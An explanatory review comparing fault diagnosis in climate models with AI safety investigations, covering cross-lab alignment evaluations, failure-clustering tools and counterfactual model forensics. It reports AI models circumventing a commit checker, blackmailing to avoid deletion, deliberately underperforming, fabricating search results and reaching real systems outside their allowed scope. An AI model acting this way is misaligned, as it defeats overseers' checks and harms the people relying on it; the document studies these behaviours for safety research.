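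Sometimes the error comes from a model's input. Bukovsky and colleagues (2017) studied regional climate models, which simulate one area in detail and take the conditions at its edges from a global model. The simulations that used one particular global model, HADCM, projected very different changes in the jet stream over North America from the others. Their jet stream was already too weak and in the wrong place before any climate change was simulated, so the scientists did not trust the projected changes.

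The best-known recent case is the overly warm climate model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Mayernik, who works at NCAR, explains in *Credibility via Coupling* (2021) that the centre ran the model nearly 300 times while developing a new version. In many of these runs, the simulated twentieth-century temperatures did not follow the observed ones. The results also depended on whether the team used the record of past emissions prepared for CMIP's fifth phase or its sixth. These records cover aerosols, tiny airborne particles around which cloud droplets form, and the team found that the model's cloud components were the main cause of the change in results.

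The team still did not know whether the fault was in the model, the emissions data or both. At one stage, the model came close to the observed warming with the older data but not with the newer. The newer data had contained errors, and their compilers had issued corrections, one of them after users, including the NCAR team, found mistakes. When no more errors turned up, the team kept changing the model until it gave acceptable results with the newer data.

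But the finished model predicted 5.3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, more than earlier models had, and the team traced this to clouds as well. When scientists simulated the coldest part of the last ice age, the model became unstable. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, restoring an older sub-model for the particles inside clouds made the model behave as expected. Scientists then found and corrected wrong settings for the concentrations of these particles. Hundreds of development runs had narrowed the search to clouds but had not revealed the faulty settings. In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, Castillo Brache (2022) uses the NCAR case to criticise Lenhard and Winsberg's argument.

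### Changing one thing at a time

A single centre can follow Schneider's "first law" and make one change at a time to the numerical methods, the physical sub-models or the conditions it gives the model. This is a good rule, but a centre that follows it cannot detect changes that matter only in combination.

Suppose an old and a new version of a model differ in ten ways, such as the cloud scheme, the grid and the emissions data. A scientist can test each change separately in 11 runs, one of the old version and one for each change. Testing every combination of old and new settings takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

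| Most changes made together | New combinations to run | Total runs, including the old version |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 11 |
| Two | 45 | 56 |
| Three | 120 | 176 |
| All ten | 848 (every group of four or more) | 1,024 |

The 11 runs therefore leave out 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 848 larger groups. To see how this could mislead someone, take two of the changes and some invented numbers. The old version has no error. The new cloud scheme alone makes the model 0.2°C too warm, the new emissions data alone make it 0.1°C too warm, and the two together make it 0.9°C too warm. In general:

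error with both changes = effect of clouds + effect of emissions + interaction

Here the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6°C. Someone who had tested each change separately would expect an error of 0.3°C and would not know what caused the other 0.6°C.

The result also depends on which version the scientist starts from. Adding the new clouds to the old version raises the error by 0.2°C. Removing them from the version with both changes lowers the error from 0.9 to 0.1°C, a fall of 0.8°C. Either figure is a defensible answer to how much of the error the clouds cause, which supports Lenhard and Winsberg's doubts about saying how much each part contributes. The scientist can still say what would happen if the centre went back to the old clouds, which is usually what someone repairing a model needs to know.

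A practical compromise for the ten differences is to test each one twice, by adding it to the old version and by removing it from the new one. This takes 22 runs. If a change has very different effects in the two tests, it must interact with something else, although some interactions can cancel out and be missed. Knowledge of the physics then helps scientists choose which pairs to test. At NCAR, for example, scientists already knew that aerosols affect clouds, so emissions and clouds were an obvious pair.

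### What carries over to neural networks

A trained neural network usually takes far less computing to run than a climate model, so researchers can do many more tests. But it is hard to know what to change, because the parts that form during training have no names.

O'Loughlin and colleagues, who come from philosophy and climate science, distinguish three kinds of understanding that apply to both sorts of model. *Instrumental* understanding is knowing how well a model performs on a test. *Statistical* understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Component-level* understanding is being able to trace the model's behavior to a part of it.

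Many common methods for explaining neural networks give only statistical understanding. For instance, one group of researchers measured how strongly each input affected the output of a network that predicted temperatures near the ground, and found that the network relied mostly on air temperatures higher up. This reliance is physically plausible, but the finding does not explain how the network used those temperatures to calculate the ones near the ground.

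Different methods can also give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. In interviews that O'Loughlin and colleagues cite, 84% of practitioners said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. In a related online study, 86% of the responses about how to settle these disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

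O'Loughlin and colleagues also give examples of component-level understanding. In one, a neural network for weather forecasting became unstable when forecasting ten or more days ahead. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that breaks a pattern down into waves. The form they had used suits a flat map whose opposite edges join up, and it handles the Earth's poles badly. Bonev and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the new network remained stable for up to a year of simulated weather. But people had chosen this step and knew what it did, as with a parameterisation in a climate model, so the case shows little about parts that form during training.

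Designers can also give a network parts with a known purpose. Beucler and colleagues built a network for simulating convection with layers that force its output to conserve energy and water. It did better than an unconstrained network in a climate 4°C warmer than the one they were trained on, but worse in the familiar climate. A third network, which was only penalised during training for breaking the conservation laws, also did well in the warmer climate. With the built-in layers, though, scientists know why the output obeys the laws. It is hard to see an equivalent for a language model, since no equation defines a truthful or obedient answer.

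In a network that generates pictures, Bau and colleagues (2018) found groups of units that were responsible for particular things, such as trees or doors, though nobody had designed them to be. Switching off the units for trees removed trees from the picture and left the rest largely unchanged. The researchers also traced visual flaws to certain units and removed the flaws by acting on those units. They had therefore diagnosed a fault in a learned part. Investigators of language models often find such a diagnosis harder to check, whereas anyone can see whether a tree or a flaw has disappeared from a picture.

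*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes similar work on a language model. It examines *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers of one narrow kind, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after this fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the activity as a combination of a few *features* from a long list.

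One feature that had become more active was strongest in text quoting morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model start giving harmful answers, and suppressing it made harmful answers less common in the misaligned model. Because these tests changed the feature directly, they are better evidence that it causes harmful answers than a correlation would be.

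There are several objections to treating the feature as the faulty part. The autoencoder's list is only one way to describe the activity, and training another autoencoder can produce a different list. Artificially strengthening a feature shows that it can produce the behaviour, not that it normally does. Suppressing it may also disturb other computations that use the same numbers. This is another example of fuzzy modularity. O'Loughlin and colleagues themselves suggest that scientists may also need to understand how components interact.

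The feature is also an intermediate step in the failure. The researchers already knew that the bad training examples had caused the misalignment, because they had supplied those examples. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour, and they did not need to identify the feature first to do this.

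## What can a shared test suite show?

A shared test suite can show whether different models have the same fault, because several groups use the same tasks and scoring rules. Investigators need to know this before they look for a cause inside a model. If one model fails a task that the others pass, investigators can start with whatever sets that model apart. If every model fails, the cause may be something the models have in common, such as a training method, or the task may be impossible.

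The groups also need the same harness and instructions, because a result can depend on how well these suit a particular model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company EPAM Systems, describes a reworded prompt for sorting users' requests. The new wording improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, reduced it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third.

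Each group should also repeat its runs, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The EPAM team measured a gain of 23.3 points from a change, then a loss of 9.3 points when it repeated the experiment.

### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company used the other's public programming interface, so it had only query access, the lowest level. Each also relaxed some external filters on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain that Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

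Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For most of this work, an agent based on Claude invented situations and played the user in thousands of long conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the two Claude models and compared the results with those of its four models.

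| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Flattering users or encouraging apparent delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of the conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
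| Keeping to safeguards under pressure | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Stating falsehoods as facts | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but saw worrying behaviour from all of them in its simulations. Its report is slightly inconsistent about o4-mini. The summary ranks it alongside o3, but the detailed results group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as models that did worse on many measures.

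Flattery appeared in models from both companies, which suggests a shared cause. The cause may be training on human ratings, which can reward agreement, but neither company could check this with its tests. Models from the same company differed in how readily they helped with harmful requests. OpenAI noted that its reasoning models tended to do best and took this as support for training models to reason. It also ran some tests on the same Claude model with reasoning on and off, which is a better comparison. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning on, and the Claude models also did better with it off in one test of safeguards, so reasoning alone cannot explain the pattern.

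Each company used its own harness. Anthropic's was built for Claude and gave models their tool instructions as plain text instead of through the dedicated mechanism in OpenAI's interface. Almost certainly for this reason, GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. The harness also did not keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. The same limitation affected a test of whether models could carry out sabotage unnoticed, although that test used each interface's own mechanism for tools. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could use tools without its earlier reasoning.

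OpenAI's tests also had problems. In one, the company replayed conversations word for word to Claude that people had found while searching for ways to make OpenAI's own models fail, though Claude may have different weaknesses. On a benchmark of safeguards, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. It often marked an answer as a failure when the model had steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly.

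Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The exercise is good evidence that certain behaviours occur in certain models, but weaker evidence about which developer's models are safer.

### Shared tools and joint tests by governments

Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and a tester may not know how to get the best from another company's model. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers. OpenAI wanted more standard software for running tests, and thought independent evaluators such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, should work on this.

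Some of this software is already free to use. UK AISI maintains Inspect, a framework for writing a test once and running it on models from different developers. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an auditing agent that, like the one in the exercise, invents situations, talks to the model and scores the transcripts. If two groups use the same tool with the same settings, they can rule out the tool as the cause of a difference in their results.

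In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes led an exercise in which several teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Differences between the teams' results therefore had to come from their methods or from chance.

### An intercomparison project for learned climate models

Climate scientists have since applied AMIP's design to newer climate models that learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes. What these models learn replaces some or all of the equations in a conventional model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them from six groups, including Google Research, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2).

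As in AMIP, the organisers give every model the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, here for 1979 to 2024, and ask every group for the same outputs. Each group runs its model five times, documents how it trained the model and supplies the results in CMIP's format so that existing software can analyse them.

Learned models can memorise the answers, so the organisers also limit training to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and to the years up to 2014. The last ten years serve as a test. AMIP had kept carbon dioxide at a fixed level, and AIMIP likewise does not let models use its changing level as an input. The gas builds up so steadily that a model could infer the date from it and learn when each major El Niño happened. One group went past the 2014 cutoff and trained its model, DLESyM, on data up to June 2016, which may have given it an advantage in the test.

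The learned models reproduced the period's average climate well, usually with smaller errors than the conventional model the team included for comparison. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the best of them had half the conventional model's error in quantities such as air temperature near the ground. This comparison favours the learned models because the team scored them against ERA5, the same record they were trained on. ERA5 also has faults, especially in rainfall.

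Most of the models were too cold in the test decade, and most underestimated how much the weather varies from day to day, typically by 2 to 10%. These errors are widespread enough to suggest a common cause. Other errors were specific to particular models. Three of the eight clearly underestimated the recent warming, while the rest followed it more closely, and the places that warmed too much or too little differed from model to model.

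The organisers also asked for runs in which the whole sea surface was 2 or 4°C warmer. The models disagreed far more in these runs than they had about the past, and some gave what Henn calls physically implausible results. Nobody has observations of such a world, so the team can only compare these runs with conventional models' predictions. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that doing well on the historical test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a climate model.

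Comparing ArchesWeather with ArchesWeatherGen comes close to isolating a single change. ArchesWeather produces one forecast, and ArchesWeatherGen adds a second network that generates random variations around such a forecast. ArchesWeatherGen tended to underestimate daily variation the least of all the learned models, which suggests that the second network helps. Most of the other models differ in so many ways that they form another ensemble of opportunity.

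### Sorting failures into kinds

A suite may produce hundreds of failures, and a total score doesn't show whether they are one fault repeated or many different ones. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to find and sort failures in language models. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks. One model, which can search the web and run code, writes a new question, either on a topic unlike those already covered or by making a small change to an earlier question. It also checks the correct answer. The model under test then answers the question, and a third model marks the answer.

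The program has a limited budget, so it must choose which earlier question to build on. It gives each one a priority:

priority = f/n + β√(ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of new questions built on this one, f is how many of those the model got wrong, N is the corresponding count for the question one step back in the search, and β sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose β is 1 and N is 20. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries gets 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, and one with 1 failure in 2 tries gets 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72. The program chooses the second, which scores higher because it has been tried only twice.

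To sort the failures, the program adds a description of the error to each question and converts the text into a list of numbers, so that similar errors lie close together. It then finds dense clusters and leaves the outliers unsorted. A model describes each cluster using a few typical failures and failures at the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help it describe where the weakness stops.

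DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters, and the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 smaller ones. ProbeLLM works only for questions with a checkable answer. Its error rates do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because it specifically searches for failures.

With agents, a single failure may involve many actions, and it is harder to tell which one went wrong. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, extend the approach to agents and add a test of each proposed explanation:

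1. A model turns a benchmark task that the agent has failed into a new task with its own files, instructions, automatic checker and reference solution. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. Another model reviews the task for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.
2. The agent attempts the task. If it fails, a model reads the transcript and proposes what the agent did wrong, at what stage, under what condition, and what it should have done.
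3. The system writes "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change details such as the subject or file format, and runs the same agent on them. If the error recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, the system labels it agent behaviour. If it never recurs, the system labels it specific to the original task.
4. The system groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group. It keeps a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

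For example, an agent might correctly add up figures in a spreadsheet but stop before saving the report. A related task could ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. If it again stops before saving, the spreadsheet probably didn't cause the failure.

Grouping can go wrong when failure A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. To prevent this, the system requires the average similarity within a group to exceed, by a set margin, the greatest similarity between any member and any outsider. When the team removed this rule in a trial with 961 failures, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 failures.

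The team studied 22 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one configuration. Nine pairs of configurations were closely related, with either the same model in two harnesses or two versions of a model in one harness. Four of these pairs (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%).

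This is consistent with some faults persisting when a developer updates a model or changes its harness. But there are only nine pairs, and several share a configuration. The search also adapted to each agent, so a fault that appears in only one configuration may have gone untested in the others. To compare failure rates more fairly, the team ran configurations 18 times each across the same five tasks. Kimi K3 failed 22% of its runs and GPT-5.4-nano failed 94%. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 9 to 45% and 74 to 99%, but they do not overlap.

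Of the 119 explanations that reached the sibling tests, only 20 met the standard for agent behaviour. In 48 cases the error never recurred, in 26 it recurred too rarely, and in 25 the team had fewer than three siblings. A plausible reading of one transcript is therefore weak evidence of how an agent generally behaves. The 20 successes show only that the error recurs when the suspected condition is present, because Huang and colleagues did not remove the condition to see whether the error stopped.

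### Checking the test before the model

When every model fails a task, the task itself may be faulty. The ProbeAgent team examined nine tasks that every agent it tried had failed. The reference solutions passed all nine, so the tasks were at least possible.

Many of the tasks that models wrote for ProbeAgent had other defects. In 1,451 rounds of task building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewing model rejected 638 of those that passed. In 565 rounds, an agent could have passed without doing the work. In 323, the checker did not test what the instructions required, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that was not in the instructions.

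Published, widely used benchmarks can be faulty too. Huang and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 study of a well-known benchmark in which models repair real software. The study attributed about 33% of the successful repairs to leaked solutions and 31% to weak tests. Such defects make models look better than they are, while a checker with hidden requirements makes them look worse.

Grynets and colleagues propose a fixed order of checks for any surprising result. They based it largely on mistakes in their own tests of an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL.

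| Order | Question | What the team had found in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outage | Did a service fail during the run? | One outage had gone into the records as 109 failed translations |
| 2. Harness | Does the problem occur without the model? | An installation fault accounted for about 32 of 41 blocked units of code |
| 3. Metric | Would an agent that does nothing score well? | An empty translation beat the real agent on every main score published so far |
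| 4. Noise | Is the difference larger than the variation between repeated runs? | An apparent gain of 18.7 points was smaller than the 20.3-point spread |
| 5. Model and application | Which stage fails first? | The cheaper model had begun to leave Oracle-style placeholders in its code |

The empty translation did well partly because the metric compared the new program's output with Oracle's and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units. The team now accepts a main score only if a reference agent scores higher on it than an agent that does nothing.

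To avoid mistaking noise for an effect, the team runs each version repeatedly and reports an effect only if the difference between the two averages is larger than the sum of the two ranges, where a range is the gap between a version's best and worst runs. This rule prevents many false alarms but also misses real effects. In the team's simulation with five runs of each version, a difference had to be about 5.8 times the standard deviation of a single run for the rule to detect it 80% of the time. The team therefore also uses an ordinary statistical test and labels a result "suggestive" if it passes only that test.

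A model that writes malformed tool commands can easily look like a broken harness, and the two were hard to tell apart in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. Grynets and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify the order by arguing that a faulty test can look like any fault in the system, but not the other way round. The order still makes practical sense, because checking a log for an outage usually takes less work than investigating a model.

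### From a shared symptom to a cause

A sound test suite can show where models fail and how often, but not why. It also shows only how they behave under test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

Comparing the AIMIP models can narrow down why some of them warmed too little, but it cannot establish the cause. AIMIP banned all eight models from using carbon dioxide as an input, and several still followed the warming fairly well, so the ban cannot be the whole explanation. It might still matter for some models. Ai2's model, ACE2.1-ERA5, was among those that warmed too little, and an earlier version of it did use carbon dioxide. Comparing the two versions would not show whether the ban contributed, because Ai2 also changed the training period and parts of the network. To find out, Ai2 would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they receive carbon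 dioxide and run both through the same test.

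## How do investigators test an explanation of a failure?

Investigators can often test an explanation without training a new model. They edit the task in which a language model misbehaved, run the same model again and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called a *counterfactual test*, and it is the main tool of *model forensics*, the investigation of why a model did something alarming.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the Alignment Forum post on warning shots, takes possible explanations from the model's chain of thought and tests them in this way. The researchers practised on six simulated settings in which models behave badly. Nobody knows for certain why the models do so, so the researchers judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

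### From an incident to a test

Investigators start by reproducing the incident. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, they can do this only if the developer kept at least the transcript and copies of the files the model was working on. If the model also used live websites or services, another language model may have to imitate their replies. Investigators then repeat the run many times to learn how often the behaviour occurs.

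Next, investigators read many transcripts by hand. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour, but it is a good source of ideas about what to test. Investigators would lose this source if future models stopped reasoning in readable text. In a very long run, they can restart the model from different points to find the stretch that led to the bad action.

The investigators then work out where the candidate explanations predict different results. A test cannot help them choose between confusion and disobedience if both would produce the same result. Writing down the predictions before the test keeps anyone from adjusting an explanation to fit the result. Some of the predictions can come from a maintained list of known errors and their telltale effects.

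Finally, investigators run the tests and report what remains undecided. According to the post, a clean test is hard to design. An edit may remove only part of the suspected cause, or change something else as well. Removing one factor may also have no effect because another is enough to produce the behaviour. The same kind of interaction makes climate models hard to diagnose.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automates counterfactual tests. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, and a separate model judges how well the results support the agent's explanation. A complete investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

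In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function that picks a random number. Its two inputs were named "max" and "min", and with the values 10 and 2 the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

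Most explanations are harder to confirm. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they treat only the measured effect of each edit as established.

### The case of the blocked commit

The Alignment Forum post describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to improve how a code library checks *types* (whether each piece of data is a number, text or something else). Kimi had to install a checker that runs before every *commit* (a saved change to the project), add a small marker file and commit that file.

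The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all first or violate the instructions by getting its commit through another way. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work", and sometimes a claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

These remarks suggested that Kimi was avoiding effort. It might instead have misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone. The researchers tested both explanations.

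If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used fewer workarounds when there was less to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. This is good evidence that the amount of work mattered, but a model that doubted it could fix so many errors might show the same pattern.

If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should make the same mistake when asked what someone else ought to do in that situation, and at least sometimes advise leaving the errors. Kimi never gave that advice when asked.

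Asking in the third person matters because a model may judge its own conduct differently from another's. In another test from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked in the first person, but never when they asked in the third person. This difference also limits what Kimi's answers about the type errors can show. Kimi could work out the right course when asked, but it may not have used this knowledge when making its decision during the task.

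The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They reasoned that if it knew, it would try to hide what it had done. They let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work, where a narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi was trying to hide workarounds, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using one than after fixing all the errors, but it did not.

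Finding no concealment is weak evidence that Kimi did not know. It may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, failed to understand what the two kinds of review would reveal, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. The post recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction unless there is a strong reason to think the test would have worked. A *positive control* could provide such a reason, for example if a model already known to hide its work chose the narrow review.

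The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but says this could easily be wrong. It uses the third-person answers only to rule out a mistake. They could also be some evidence of a knowing violation, because Kimi evidently could tell what it was supposed to do.

### When the first explanation changes

In one well-known kind of test, a model learns that someone plans to delete it and can blackmail that person. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs of one such test, which suggested a drive for self-preservation, but the prompt had also told it to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Hopman and colleagues report that the rate fell to 18% when they removed this instruction. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible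 effect on the rate.

The instruction therefore caused most of the blackmail in that test. The fall does not explain the remaining 18% or why the instruction had such a strong effect. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests.

The post's other cases include these four:

| Model | Behaviour | Alarming explanation | What investigators found |
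|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Made up web search results after testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic | Deception | The model treated the material as an attack, which its training had taught it to ignore |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke an instruction to use only one tool when that tool was faulty | Deliberate deception | The behaviour stopped when the instructions covered a faulty tool |
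| Kimi K2 Thinking | Wrote the answers to practice problems into a prompt meant to improve general maths skills | Cheating for a better score | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it risked doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 | Did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment | Deliberate underperformance to protect itself | It often took the document as an instruction to do badly |

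Some of these results are also consistent with the alarming explanation. Kimi may have stopped because the notes made it notice a lapse of judgement, as the post suggests, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop when it had to report on itself. Similarly, a clearer instruction helps a confused model, but it may also restrain a model that would exploit a vague rule and obey an explicit one. Investigators who try enough edits will probably find one that makes the behaviour disappear, so they should choose an edit whose effect would differ depending on which explanation is true.

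Test designers can remove some of the uncertainty about a model's motives in advance. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 settings its researchers built and revised. It recommends ruling out ambiguous or conflicting instructions, because either could explain bad behaviour without a bad motive.

A behaviour can also have several causes. *Why did my model do that?* gives an example in which Kimi K2.5 handled funding emails. A document showed that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the surveillance material was replaced with something mundane, Kimi added no warnings.

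The researchers then tested individual motives. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several factors together reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once several other motives were gone. Testing one factor at a time would miss this interaction.

### A reassuring explanation that Anthropic withdrew

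In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation.

This explanation relied on the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The company now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing its task.

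Anthropic was most concerned about a run by Claude Mythos 5. To find out whether the model could recognise a real system, investigators showed separate copies of it each tool output from the run, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something in the lengthy run led it to interpret the evidence differently.

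The investigators then edited the transcript and restarted the model just before it settled on its harmful plan. If the model had chosen the plan because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it less likely to go ahead. When the investigators added stronger signs that the network was real, the share of restarts in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

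The belief still mattered, however. When the investigators added a line explicitly stating that the computer was on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing the original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were within the task's scope also helped, but its effect wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions gave it a kind of momentum, which may also have biased how it read new evidence.

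Asking the model for its reasons was less informative. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The wording of the question also affected its answers. Restarting the model from an edited transcript has a weakness too, because the transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which it may continue.

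Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This choice is debatable, since relying on the chain of thought had led to the mistaken explanation. The company also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, so the investigation explained more about what sustained the behaviour than about how the model acquired it.

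### Can tools that read a model's internals replace these tests?

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs, into words. The translations gave weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. These tools do not rely on what the model says about itself, but they may not show what caused an action.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools of this kind. An agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. CHIVE had already run each edit, so the researchers knew the answers. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools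 improved the agents' estimates compared with reading the transcript alone.

The tools' output usually described the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. One tool's output included an explicit link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the behaviour, such as coding slips and odd choices in stories, was simpler than what safety investigators study. They still advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

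### Do models have motives to find?

Explaining a failure as "laziness" or "self-preservation" assumes that the model has fairly stable motives. An objection in the Alignment Forum post, credited mostly to Jack Lindsey, is that one part of a network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, and that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text but not at the next. If Claude blackmails someone in a test, it is unclear whether this reveals anything about its general character.

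The post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. This definition lets investigators speak of motives without claiming that the model has a human-like mind. If Kimi is lazy in this sense, it should also take shortcuts in other tedious tasks. If it does not, "lazy" only describes what it did in one test.

The emails about the surveillance company show how such a prediction can fail. If Kimi K2.5 had acted only out of ethical concern, the recipient should have made little difference. But Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too. The answer to Lindsey's objection is reasonable, but it means that nobody can establish a motive from one incident.

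### How much several weak tests can prove

Investigators seldom find one decisive piece of evidence, so they have to combine weaker ones. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that before any tests, the odds are 9 to 1 that a bad action was a mistake and not a knowing violation. The probability of a violation is then 10%. Each test result changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds of violation = old odds × (chance of this result if a violation ÷ chance of this result if a mistake)

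If the first result is four times more likely under a violation than under a mistake, the odds of a violation go from 1:9 to 4:9, and its probability rises to about 31%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the odds to 16:9, a probability of 64%. After two fairly strong results, a violation is more likely than not, but the probability of a mistake is still 36%.

By the same rule, Kimi's lack of concealment is only weak evidence against a violation. Suppose a model that knew it was breaking the rules would have a one in four chance of showing this in the review test, and an innocent model would never do so. Finding nothing is then three-quarters as likely under a violation as under a mistake, so it lowers the probability of a violation only from 10% to about 8%.

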